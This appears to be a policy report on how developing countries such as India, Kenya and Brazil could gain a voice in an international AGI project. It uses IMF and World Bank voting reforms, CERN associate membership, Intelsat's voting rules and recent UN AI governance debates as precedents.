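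An elected seat seems the best compromise for most regions. It gives Kenya or Nigeria a mandate without ranking one permanently above the other, though it would need to carry more votes than an ordinary newcomer gets to be worth contesting. India is different because it is unlikely to accept a shared seat, and it is so large that a neighbour's objections would be hard-pressed to cancel the acceptance gained by including it. If India became a founder, the treaty could bar any founder from voting on the standing or admission of a state with which it has a territorial dispute. The UN Charter has a similar rule for some Security Council votes, but members have mostly ignored it, so an AGI treaty would need to make abstention automatic. India would give up little by agreeing, since it could not exclude Pakistan on its own.

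## Voting reform at the IMF and the World Bank

Votes at the IMF and the World Bank depend mainly on money, as they would in Forethought's AGI project. From 2008 onwards, members of both institutions agreed to give developing countries more say. Both publish every member's voting share, so anyone can calculate how much those countries gained.

### How the IMF counts votes

The IMF lends to governments that are struggling to pay their foreign bills. Each member pays in a sum called its quota, which also determines how much it can normally borrow. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDR of quota, plus a number of "basic votes" that is the same for everyone. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account and is worth somewhat more than a dollar. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) puts Ethiopia's quota at 300.7 million SDR and its votes at 4,459.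 So about 3,007 of those votes come from the quota and 1,452 are basic votes, which raise Ethiopia's share from 0.06 per cent of the quotas to 0.09 per cent of the votes.

Basic votes make up 5.502 per cent of the IMF's total votes, close to the 5 per cent of equity that Forethought would divide equally among countries in good standing. A fixed percentage protects small states better than a fixed number of votes. Before the 2008 reform, each member had 250 basic votes however much quotas grew, so the share of basic votes fell from about 11 per cent at the IMF's founding to about 2 per cent.

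A formula guides the size of quotas. According to the IMF, it gives a weight of 50 per cent to a country's share of world output, 30 per cent to its openness to trade and other foreign payments, 15 per cent to how much its foreign receipts and capital flows vary, and 5 per cent to its reserves. A "compression factor" then narrows the gap between the calculated quota shares of large and small economies. But members negotiate the actual quotas, and they cannot change a country's quota without its consent.

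At the IMF, loans and most other business need a simple majority, and the executive board usually settles them without a formal vote. Changing quotas, amending the founding treaty, creating new reserve assets and expelling a member all need 85 per cent of the vote. The United States has 16.5 per cent, so the other 190 members cannot do any of these without it. Members raised the threshold from 80 to 85 per cent in 1978, when the American share had fallen to about a fifth. The United States still has less power at the IMF than it would have in Forethought's project, because it cannot pass anything at the IMF alone.

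Other groups can block too. On current quotas, the five original BRICS countries have about 14.1 per cent of the votes, just short of a veto. Indonesia, which joined BRICS in 2025, has less than 1 per cent, but that takes the group past the 15 per cent it needs. Indonesia's votes therefore matter to a united BRICS out of proportion to their share, though India and China would have to want to block the same thing.

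### Two reforms and a five-year wait

The IMF's *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas* (2010) reported widespread dissatisfaction with the distribution of votes, and a common view that this undermined the institution's effectiveness and legitimacy. Members had already agreed on a first reform package in 2008, which introduced a new quota formula, tripled basic votes and raised quotas for 54 countries. It took effect in 2011.

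The second, larger package, agreed in December 2010, doubled total quotas and moved more than 6 per cent of them to emerging and developing countries. It also put Brazil, China, India and Russia among the ten largest members. The IMF set October 2012 as the target date. The Obama administration had negotiated and supported the package, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016) announced the following month that the reforms had taken effect, more than three years after the target date.

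The table gives percentages of total votes. The row for sub-Saharan Africa adds up the votes of about 45 countries, so it is approximate.

| | Early 2006 | After the 2008 package | After the 2010 package |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| India | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Brazil | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| United States | 17.0 | 16.7 | 16.5 |

China gained far more than any other country. Sub-Saharan Africa's share ended slightly lower than it began, because the second package cut the shares of the region's two largest members, South Africa and Nigeria. Some of the votes that went to large emerging economies therefore came from other developing countries. The same could happen in an AGI project that took India's share from a fixed reserve for the rest of the world.

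India's own gain looks smaller beside its economic growth. In 2006 India produced about 1.8 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and had 1.9 per cent of the votes. By 2016 it had 3.0 per cent of output and 2.6 per cent of the votes. Its share of output has since reached about 3.5 per cent, while its share of the votes has not changed. After two reforms meant to make votes reflect economic weight, India's share of the votes has gone from slightly above its share of output to about a quarter below it. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, titled its piece on the reforms *IMF reforms India China gets more voting rights but not enough*.

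### Who is under-represented?

Whether emerging and developing countries as a group have a fair share of IMF votes depends heavily on how one measures output. Their economies look smaller at market exchange rates than at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for their lower prices. Tran, in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform*, puts their share of world output at 42.7 per cent on the first measure and 58.9 per cent on the second. They have about 41 per cent of the votes, which is close to fair on the first measure but far too low on the second. The current quota formula combines the two measures, with more weight on market rates.

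China accounts for most of the gap. It produces about 17 per cent of world output at market rates but has 6 per cent of the votes. The other developing countries have about 26 per cent of output and 35 per cent of the votes, so they are over-represented on that measure. Realigning votes with market output would therefore give China many more votes but do little for Kenya, which helps explain why it is so hard to win support for the change in Washington.

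Any large transfer of votes would also have to come mainly from Europe, since the United States has about a quarter of world output but only 16.5 per cent of the votes. Belgium's quota is 1.35 per cent of the total and Indonesia's is 0.98 per cent, although Indonesia has more than twenty times as many people and a larger economy.

### More money, same shares

The IMF's most recent reform, the Sixteenth General Review, would raise every member's quota by 50 per cent and leave the distribution of shares unchanged. The IMF's governors approved it in December 2023. According to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, which explains the US administration's request to Congress, the United States would keep its veto and no other country would gain relative power. These terms help win votes in Congress, but they give India or Brazil little reason to regard the IMF as more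 legitimate.

Even this reform has stalled. According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), 132 members with 72.78 per cent of quotas had consented by late October 2025, and the United States was not among them. If every other member had consented, the total would have been about 82.6 per cent, short of the required 85. In May 2026 the board moved the deadline again, to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment to authorise the American quota increase. On 14 October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking Congress's approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

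Talks on realignment have moved even more slowly. Governors had asked for possible approaches, including a new formula, by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, noted in its *IMFC chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025) that ministers had postponed this until spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. The IMF (2026) published eight, the Diriyah Guiding Principles, in April 2026. They call for votes that better reflect members' place in the world economy and for protecting the poorest members' shares, but also for avoiding "excessive change" to any member's share in one review. They contain no formula, figures or dates.

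In *Statement*, Al-Sayari, governor of the Saudi central bank, called the principles a historic milestone after "nearly two decades of impasse". That overstates the impasse, since the 2010 package took effect during those years, but it shows how low expectations had fallen. Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) reports that ministers endorsed the principles at a meeting that ended, for the eighth time, without a joint statement. Bessent accepts that a future realignment should follow economic weight and use a new formula. But he also wants future reviews to depend on whether the IMF needs more resources, and he says it has enough, so his terms could delay realignment for a long time.

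The founders of an AGI project could expect the same trouble if they promised India a larger share later. Changing the shares would mean amending the treaty, which the United States could block. A president might also make the promise in good faith and then fail to get the amendment through Congress. India would do better to insist on its share at the start, or on a rule that adjusts shares automatically.

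### The World Bank's voice reform

The World Bank lends mainly for development, and its main lending arm also weights votes by shareholding. In 2010 its members agreed to a "voice reform" that raised the voting share of developing and transition countries from 44.1 to 47.2 per cent, close to parity. But the Bank's category included some countries that were already rich, such as Saudi Arabia. Vestergaard and Wade, in *Protecting Power* (2013), counted only low- and middle-income countries and found that their share rose from about 35 to 38 per cent. China's share went from 2.8 to 4.4 per cent and India's from 2.8 to 2.9.

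The Bank's members agreed to review shareholdings every five years. The largest change after that came with a capital increase in 2018, which raised China's voting share to about 5.7 per cent. Space War's *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* (2018) reports that the same deal raised borrowing costs for better-off countries like China, and that no middle-income country was happy about this. They accepted it because the Bank would have more to lend. The review due in 2020 produced no further shift.

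The deal also covered the International Finance Corporation, which invests in private companies. The United States declined to buy new shares in it, so the American share would fall below the 20 per cent needed to block later capital increases. Members agreed to raise the required majority from 80 to 85 per cent, as they had at the IMF forty years earlier. A newcomer to an AGI project should therefore ask who can change the voting thresholds as well as how many votes it will get.

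### Did votes or chairs change anything?

The effect of India's extra 0.3 per cent of IMF votes on policy would be hard to detect, because the board seldom votes. The best-known change that emerging economies wanted came before they gained votes. In 2012 the IMF accepted that governments may sometimes be right to restrict flows of foreign capital, after decades of discouraging it. *Ruling Capital* (Gallagher, 2015) partly credits coordination among Brazil and other emerging economies on the board. Congress had not yet approved the 2010 package, so those governments must have relied on persuasion, evidence from recent crises and their growing economic importance.

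There is better evidence about the effect of board seats. The IMF and World Bank boards each have 25 directors, most of whom represent a group of countries, and the members of a group often take turns to supply the director. In *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (2010), Kaja and Werker found that developing countries received roughly twice as much from the Bank's main lending arm while one of their nationals sat on the board, but found no such effect at the arm that lends to the poorest countries on easy terms. In *Membership No Longer Has Its Privileges* (2013), Morrison found that countries on the board also received more from that second arm during the Cold War, but not afterwards.

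If these results are right, a chair mostly helps the country that holds it, which casts doubt on the idea that Kenya could represent Africa in an AGI project. A Kenyan governor might secure more computing capacity for Kenya without changing the rules for anyone else.

Sub-Saharan Africa has had a third chair on the IMF board since November 2024. It added no votes, so three directors now share the 4.6 per cent that two used to cast. It does give the region another speaker and more staff to read papers, and each director represents fewer countries. The Diriyah principles treat the 2025 board as a baseline, which should make the chair hard to take away. The chair is too recent for anyone to know whether it has affected lending.

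### New banks

Disappointment with the IMF contributed to the creation of new institutions. In July 2014, leaders of the five BRICS countries said they were "disappointed and seriously concerned" that the 2010 IMF reforms were not in force. At the same summit they set up the New Development Bank, based in Shanghai, and a $100 billion arrangement for lending to each other in a crisis. China had proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) the year before, and it opened in January 2016, a few weeks after Congress approved the IMF reforms.

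The delay was probably not the main cause of the new banks. India had proposed a BRICS bank in early 2012, before the IMF missed its deadline. Asia was also short of money for roads and power stations, and China had savings to invest and wanted more influence. Faster reform might have made the new banks less attractive to other governments, but China would probably have founded the AIIB anyway.

The five founders of the New Development Bank contributed equally and have equal votes, and none has a veto. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), China has about 26 per cent of the votes and major decisions require 75 per cent, so China can block them alone, much as the United States can at the IMF. India joined anyway and became the AIIB's largest borrower. India evidently accepts another country's dominant vote in an institution that lends it money for railways, but a project to build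 AGI would affect its security far more.

None of these countries left the IMF, and they tied their own crisis arrangement to it. Under the original terms, a member could draw only 30 per cent of its allowance without also having an IMF programme. The five governments trusted the IMF's judgement of borrowers more than they trusted each other's, and perhaps more than their speeches suggested. A disappointed member of an AGI project might also stay in while helping to build an alternative, if it could get the chips.

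### Should those who pay have more votes?

The main defence of weighted voting is that nobody will put large sums into an institution controlled by its borrowers, who might vote themselves easy terms. The second Diriyah principle is a milder version of this argument, that voice brings responsibilities as well as rights, including effective support for the IMF. The new banks' credit ratings provide some evidence for the defence. The AIIB, which has weighted votes, has had the top rating, while the New Development Bank has had a slightly lower one from the main American agencies. But Russia's large stake in the New Development Bank also gives investors a reason to be cautious.

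The argument would be stronger for an AGI project, because the United States would contribute developers and chips as well as money.

However, the IMF does not follow this principle consistently, because it also borrows from members and these loans carry no votes. By the IMF's 2025 figures, China provides 8.7 per cent of the main standing credit arrangement and 10.9 per cent of a second set of bilateral loans, against 6.4 per cent of quotas. So China already provides more of the IMF's funding than its votes reflect. The Sixteenth Review would reduce this mismatch by shrinking the loans rather than giving China more votes.

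A more basic reply is that lenders are not the only ones taking a risk. A government that borrows from the IMF has to repay with interest, and its citizens live with the spending cuts the loan requires. Weighted voting protects lenders from losing money much more than it protects those citizens from losing their jobs. This gap in protection would be even wider in an AGI project.

### Are India and Kenya token members?

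India is more than a token member of the IMF on the four-part test set out earlier. No state has a majority there, so India's 2.6 per cent of the votes can tip a close decision, and in a large enough coalition it can block a major one. India's director sees confidential staff papers and can question the staff about them. Only members can borrow from the Fund. India can also object in public, as it did in May 2025 when it abstained on a payment of about $1 billion to Pakistan, days after the two countries exchanged missile strikes. The board approved the payment anyway, so India's influence was not enough to stop a decision that it considered a threat to its security.

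Kenya's position is weaker, and it is mostly a customer of the IMF. Its own vote, about 0.14 per cent, will almost never matter, and it shares a director with many other African countries. That director can see what other directors see, and Kenya has borrowed heavily, so the answers to the second and third questions are yes. Objecting is harder for a government that is waiting for its next payment from the IMF.

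India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya would probably have less influence as ordinary members of Forethought's project than they have at the IMF. Together they hold about 5.9 per cent of IMF votes, four times the 1.5 per cent of equity they would receive free from the project's reserve. They could buy more equity, but that equity, unlike their IMF votes, would give them no power over ordinary decisions.

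## Degrees of membership in CERN and Intelsat

All IMF members have the same kind of membership and differ only in how many votes they hold. A shared technical project can also offer countries outside the core a lower grade of membership, with lower dues and fewer rights. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has given Pakistan, India and Brazil this kind of membership. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its AGI project, admitted developing countries as ordinary members but at first limited their votes.

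### Three grades at CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, and it now has 25 full members, all of them European except Israel. In 2010 its members opened full and associate membership to states anywhere in the world. CERN has also given observer status to some states, usually for large contributions to its equipment. The table combines CERN's current rules with the rules for associates in *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017).

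| | Full member | Associate member | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly dues | In proportion to national income | At least 10% of the full rate, and at least 1 million Swiss francs | None |
| Governing council | One vote | Attends all but closed sessions, no vote | Attends open sessions, no vote |
| Staff posts | All | Temporary only, up to a ceiling | No right to apply |
| Contracts | Firms may bid | Firms may bid, up to a ceiling | No right to bid |

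The ceilings on an associate's jobs and contracts depend on how much it pays. A state that wants full membership must first spend at least two years as a separate kind of associate, with dues that start at 25 per cent of the full rate. Pakistan, India and Brazil are regular associates, so they are not on the path to full membership.

CERN's council approves the budget and research programme, chooses the director-general and admits new members. Associate members have no vote on any of this. Arun Srivastava, secretary of India's Atomic Energy Commission, told The Hindu in 2016 that the council took most decisions by consensus, so the lack of a vote may seldom matter.

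The amounts that countries pay can still make the arrangement look unfair. According to CERN, Estonia owes 2.07 million francs in 2026 and has a vote, while Pakistan owes 2.01 million and has none. India owes 18.9 million, more than 11 of the 25 full members, though that is only about a tenth of the full rate. Full members have equal votes but pay dues based on income. As a full member, India would owe roughly 189 million francs, slightly more than the United Kingdom and second only to Germany, and would get one vote out of 26, the same as Estonia.

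### How Pakistan, India and Brazil joined

All three countries had worked with CERN for decades before they became associates. Indian physicists had taken part in experiments there since the 1960s, and India helped build the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator. Pakistan agreed in 1997 to supply magnet supports worth half a million dollars for one of the collider's detectors, and later built part of the detector itself (CERN Courier, *Pakistan*, 2015).

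| | Pakistan | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement | 1994 | 1991 | 1990 |
| Formal application | 2013 | 2015 | 2012 |
| Agreement signed | December 2014 | November 2016 | March 2022 |
| Became an associate | July 2015 | January 2017 | March 2024 |
| Dues in 2026 (million francs) | 2.0 | 18.9 | 11.0 |
| Visiting researchers, end of 2024 | 35 | 158 | 141 |
| Staff return, 2024 | 1.16 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
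| Supply contracts, 2026–27 | At its ceiling | Below its share | Below its share |

Brazil took the longest to join. *Kicking-off Brazil's status as a CERN Associate Member State* (Mele 2024) dates the first talks to 2009. The process stopped in 2013 and restarted in 2019, and CERN's council approved the application in 2021. Brazil's Congress did not approve the agreement until November 2023, and The Brazilian Report reported that the papers were still on the president's desk a few weeks before the deadline. If Brazil took 15 years to join an AGI project, the project might well build AGI first.

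The staff return in the table is a country's share of CERN's staff divided by its share of the dues, so a country with its fair share scores 1. The figures come from Evrard (2025), *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN*. India's return has risen from 0.09 in 2020 to 0.32, but that is still only about a dozen people out of roughly 2,700. Pakistan's better score represents about five people, so one or two departures would change it a lot. Brazil had only just joined.

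India's grade does not fully explain its low return, since Germany's return is 0.30 and the United Kingdom's is 0.49. But those countries can do more about it. Several full members warned that their support for the laboratory's future, including its planned next collider, might depend on getting more jobs, according to a statement by CERN's director-general that Evrard quotes. CERN now makes sure that candidates from such members reach the final round. Their share of new staff rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 38 per cent in 2025, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). India could threaten to withhold its dues, but it cannot bargain over the collider because it has no vote on it.

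CERN measures contracts in the same way, over four years. In 2024, India's return on supply contracts was below 0.4 and Pakistan's was between 0.4 and 1. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* still lists India as below its fair share, along with Brazil. Firms from such countries can sometimes win a contract by matching the lowest bid. Pakistan has reached its ceiling, so its firms presumably cannot win much more unless the country pays higher dues.

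Membership did change the terms on which Indian firms work for CERN. They used to supply equipment without charge and can now sell it, Business Standard reported when India signed. But *Mega Facilities for Basic Research*, from India's Department of Science and Technology, counts only ten Indian firms involved in CERN's work.

The gains in training are harder to measure. CERN Courier's article, written from Pakistan's point of view, credits the collaboration with creating manufacturing jobs and teaching engineers new methods of design and quality control. This is plausible, but most of it happened before Pakistan became an associate. Scientists can also work at CERN without their country being an associate. China has no form of membership, yet CERN (2025) counted 472 visiting researchers from Chinese institutes at the end of 2024, more than from Pakistan, India and Brazil combined. South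 Africa had 73, twice as many as Pakistan. Associate status mainly adds jobs, contracts and a place at meetings.

### A gain, a waiting room or a slight?

The governments have mostly treated associate status as a gain. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs celebrated the country's acceptance in *Pakistan Becomes the First Associate CERN Member from Asia* (2014) and later described membership as recognition of Pakistan's scientific credentials. Indian scientists criticised their government for taking so long to join, especially after Pakistan joined. Srivastava called the right to bid for contracts the most significant result and said India could apply for full membership after two years.

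Nearly ten years after joining, India is still a regular associate. The price of full membership is probably enough to explain this. Some richer countries are regular associates too. Ireland became one in October 2025, and CERN's *Our Member States* has since added Chile and Cyprus to the list. Cyprus had been on the path to full membership but asked to leave it, partly because its physics community needed more development and funding. Slovenia stayed on that path and became a full member in June 2025. A lower grade is less insulting when a country like Ireland accepts it too, so the founders of an AGI project could make associate status more acceptable by giving it to some rich allies.

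Some Pakistanis do regard the status as a slight. CISS's *Why CERN Should Make Pakistan a Full Member Now*, an article by a researcher at an Islamabad think tank, calls the benefits "half-measures". It links the issue to Pakistan's exclusion from the Nuclear Suppliers Group and presents full membership as a test of whether scientific bodies judge countries on merit. It doesn't mention that Pakistan's dues would rise about tenfold. One article is weak evidence of Pakistani opinion, but it suggests that a country with grievances about other institutions may judge a grade of membership by what it implies about the country's rank.

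The associates have also fallen behind on their dues. CERN was still owed 77 per cent of their dues for 2024 and 50 per cent for 2025, according to the appendices to its annual report, compared with 2.3 and 0.1 per cent for full members. In 2019, 2020 and 2021 the associates had paid in full. CERN does not name the debtors, but India's share of the total charged to associates is about 44 per cent in 2026. If its share was similar in 2024, the other associates' dues added up to less than the shortfall, so India was probably behind on at least some of its payments. The cause could just as easily be slow budget procedures as discontent. CERN can absorb the shortfall because associates supply only about 3 per cent of its revenue, and an AGI project would be wise not to rely on its associates for a much larger share.

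Associate members of CERN are mostly customers by the test for tokenism. They cannot vote on the council's decisions, but they get jobs and contracts, see many of the council's discussions, and can leave. This arrangement suits a government that wants work for its engineers, but it would suit that government much less if the council were deciding when to release an AI that could replace those engineers.

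### India, Pakistan and Russia

India and Pakistan have both been associate members of CERN since January 2017. Only full members vote on admissions, so neither could keep the other out. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whichever country joined first could have done so. If anything, Pakistan's entry to CERN seems to have put pressure on India to follow. In August 2025, three months after the two countries exchanged missile strikes, a CERN team spent five days in Pakistan reviewing its membership, according to Business Recorder's *European Organisation for Nuclear Research concludes review of Pakistan's associate membership* (2025).

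So a shared project can include both rivals if neither controls the other's membership. But particle physics doesn't give either country an advantage in a war, whereas advanced AI might.

Russia was an observer at CERN until the council suspended its status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. At the end of 2023, CERN still had 779 visiting researchers from Russian institutes, more than twice as many as from India, Brazil and Pakistan combined. CERN's cooperation with Russia ended in November 2024, and at the end of that year it listed none. It still listed 305 from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow, even though the council had suspended that institute's observer status too.

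Chatham House, a British think tank, discusses CERN as a model for AI research and treats Russia's suspension as an example of how such a body can protect itself from the actions of one state. A non-aligned government might see the suspension as a warning, because Russia had no vote on it and an associate member would have none either. CERN could take more than two and a half years to end its cooperation with Russia because it publishes its results, but an AGI project with secrets to guard would have to act much faster.

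### Intelsat's first members

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to set up Intelsat. Forethought's history of the organisation shows that developing countries were central to its purpose but absent from the negotiations. The US government wanted to bring satellite communications to these countries before the Soviet Union did. It also worried that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries.

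Yet within a month of the 1962 law that committed the United States to a global system, American officials had decided to leave developing countries and the UN out of the talks. They expected developing countries to want one vote per state, which would have ended American control, and thought these countries would be easy to persuade later. They also feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay. The officials expected most opposition from European governments with colonial cable and radio networks to protect, so they wanted to bargain with those governments directly.

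Forethought reports that the United States originally held 60.1 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, based on its use of international telephones. All later members together could hold at most 17 per cent, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. To get a seat on the governing committee, a country needed a share of at least 1.5 per cent, alone or combined with others. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created, managed the system.

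Important decisions at Intelsat needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. If the newcomers held their full 17 per cent and all sided with Washington, they could pass a decision that every other founder opposed. They could not block one by themselves, because the United States could get the extra votes from Europe. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously. Even so, Intelsat's newcomers had a better chance of affecting an important decision than newcomers to Forethought's AGI project would, because Intelsat did not also require most founders to agree.

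### The permanent agreements

The 1964 agreements were temporary and required the United States to call a conference on permanent ones that would be open to all states in the UN's telecommunications agency. The Americans made this concession mainly to Europe. Everybody expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would get better terms later. They did, and the developing countries that had joined in the meantime benefited as well.

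Negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much of the traffic was American, and took management away from COMSAT by 1979. Every member state had one vote in a new assembly. A board of governors ran the organisation from day to day, and its seats depended mainly on investment shares, which followed each country's use of the satellites. Groups of at least five small users from one region could also share a governor, whatever their combined stake. Intelsat had about 80 members in 1973, most of them developing countries, and more than 140 when it became a private company in 2001.

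Developing countries had a majority in Intelsat's assembly but not on its board, where most of the important business took place. Because shares were linked to use, a country with few telephones had few votes, but it also had to invest little, which made membership affordable for countries that could never have launched a satellite.

They gained more in service than in power. Members could own their ground stations and connect directly to the world without relying on a former colonizer's cables. They received a return on their investment and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Intelsat also charged the same prices everywhere, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where they would otherwise have been much higher.

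Intelsat's choice of orbit may have been the decision that helped poor countries most, and it came before any of them had a vote. AT&T was developing satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. The US government pushed Intelsat towards satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which cheaper stations could use. It wanted to reach developing countries, and the American military wanted portable stations. The founders of an AGI project could similarly do a lot for countries that have no seat, as long as the founders' interests happened to coincide with theirs.

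By the 1990s, rich countries had less reason to support Intelsat. They had other satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War had given the United States less reason to court developing countries. Forethought attributes Intelsat's privatisation largely to this loss of support. The poorer members' votes in the assembly did not prevent it, although governments kept a small treaty organisation to hold the new company to its public service duties. Intelsat's equal prices had still lasted for about three decades.

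### Which is closer to an AGI project?

Intelsat is the closer precedent for a project that sells access to its AI while guarding the model weights. CERN's most valuable product is knowledge, which it gives away. A physicist in Nairobi can read about the discovery of the Higgs boson whether or not Kenya is a member, so a country loses little by having a low rank at CERN. An AGI project would keep its most important results secret, so a country with a low rank there would lose much more. CERN's system of dues would also suit an AGI project poorly. India pays about 1.5 per cent of CERN's contributions, and the same share of a $1 trillion training run would be $15 billion.

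The comparison with Intelsat has problems too. A government could use a satellite for years without learning how to build one, but people can use an AI's answers to train a cheaper copy, so an AGI project might restrict what some countries can use. Intelsat gave its members technical data free of charge, which an AGI project would be very unlikely to do. In the 1960s, the United States also depended on other countries in ways that an AGI project would not depend on Kenya. The United States could not run a global telephone system without ground stations on other countries' territory, and it needed their agreement to reserve radio frequencies, which governments allocated with one vote per state.

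The promise to renegotiate later is probably the part of Intelsat's history that would transfer least well to an AGI project. It worked because other countries were catching up with the United States. Forethought acknowledges that American dominance in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to give up its later influence. India would therefore do better to get the later terms it wants written into the first treaty, such as a fixed date for cutting the American vote to 40 per cent.

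## What Global South governments have asked for at the UN and AI summits

Developing countries have made many demands about AI since 2024, at the UN and at the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. They mostly ask for practical help, such as chips, money and training, much of which the founders of an AGI project could supply to countries that never joined. They also want to help write the rules for AI, which is harder to arrange for countries outside the project.

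### The promises of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, drafted by the United States and co-sponsored by more than 120 states. It called for safe and trustworthy AI and encouraged governments to help developing countries get access to the technology. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI and regulate it. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, an apparent reference to American controls on chip exports. The United States and China supported each other's resolutions, but neither resolution was binding or came with money.

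That September, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General published *Governing AI for Humanity*. They looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. The experts proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund for AI, and a network of centres for training and technical help. Governments committed themselves to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, adopted later the same month, but on funding they only asked the Secretary-General to suggest options for voluntary financing.

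The UN has since set up both bodies, but not the fund. Secretary-General António Guterres put the fund's target at $3 billion in February 2026. Five months later, ministers from Pakistan and Zimbabwe were still asking other governments to support it, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine-generated transcript of speeches in Geneva. A capacity-building network exists, with centres in countries including Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan and Kenya, but Senegal's minister was still asking for resources for it.

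UN agencies also run their own capacity-building initiatives. Officials in Geneva counted 623 across 66 UN bodies, and only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body. Together, the 623 initiatives had produced about a thousand tools and research products but much less training. Developing countries have so far received a lot of advice and little computing capacity, which gives them a reason to doubt an AGI project's promises of later benefits.

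### The vote on the scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, establishing a panel of 40 experts to assess the opportunities and risks of AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities, including capacity-building and meaningful participation (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

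Kenya coordinated the G77's position in these talks. Wanja reports in *Kenya leads Global South to historic UN Consensus on AI Governance* that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, presented the result as proof that the Global South could help design AI governance rather than merely watch. Kenya had real influence, although this was easier to achieve because the new bodies would have no power over anyone.

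The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The delegate argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

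The panel summarises existing research once a year and can't regulate anything. The American objection makes more sense as a worry that the panel's findings could later become the basis for rules. Even so, a government that objects to a report it doesn't control would probably be very reluctant to share control of an AGI project with the same countries.

None of the United States' likely partners, the eight other founding countries in Forethought's plan, voted with it. Australia, Canada and South Korea joined the European Union, which includes Germany and the Netherlands, in a statement welcoming the panel. If these governments meant what they said, some of them might support a larger role for developing countries in an AGI project, and the United States would be the government that needed persuading.

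### India's summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed* reports that all the G7 members, including the United States, signed the summit's declaration. India's technology ministry described the text as a broad consensus on using AI for economic growth and social good while "respecting national sovereignty". The United States signed this general commitment to accessible AI in the same month that it voted against the UN panel, so it evidently objects less to sharing benefits than to UN oversight.

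Some participants wanted more than access. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026) describes a session that considered how developing economies could shape AI safety standards together instead of remaining "rule-takers". This demand is more useful to an AGI project than a general call for inclusion, because a project could let outside countries help design safety tests without giving them its model weights.

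India does not want a powerful UN regulator. In June 2026 its ambassador asked the scientific panel to keep strictly to its mandate, give opportunities as much attention as risks, and avoid "political negotiation or policy prescription" (Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). India and the United States therefore both want the UN's role to stay modest, though India wants the panel to exist and to serve development. India's emphasis on opportunities is also weak evidence that an Indian delegate might not favour slowing AI down.

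### What governments asked for in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and more than 60 ministers attended.

The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and described the UN as the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on it. The group asked for permanent support for capacity-building, a working system of voluntary finance, practical partnerships from the Dialogue, and better coordination among UN bodies. It proposed judging success by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology. It argued that AI governance could not succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shaped it, but none of its four requests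 was for a vote.

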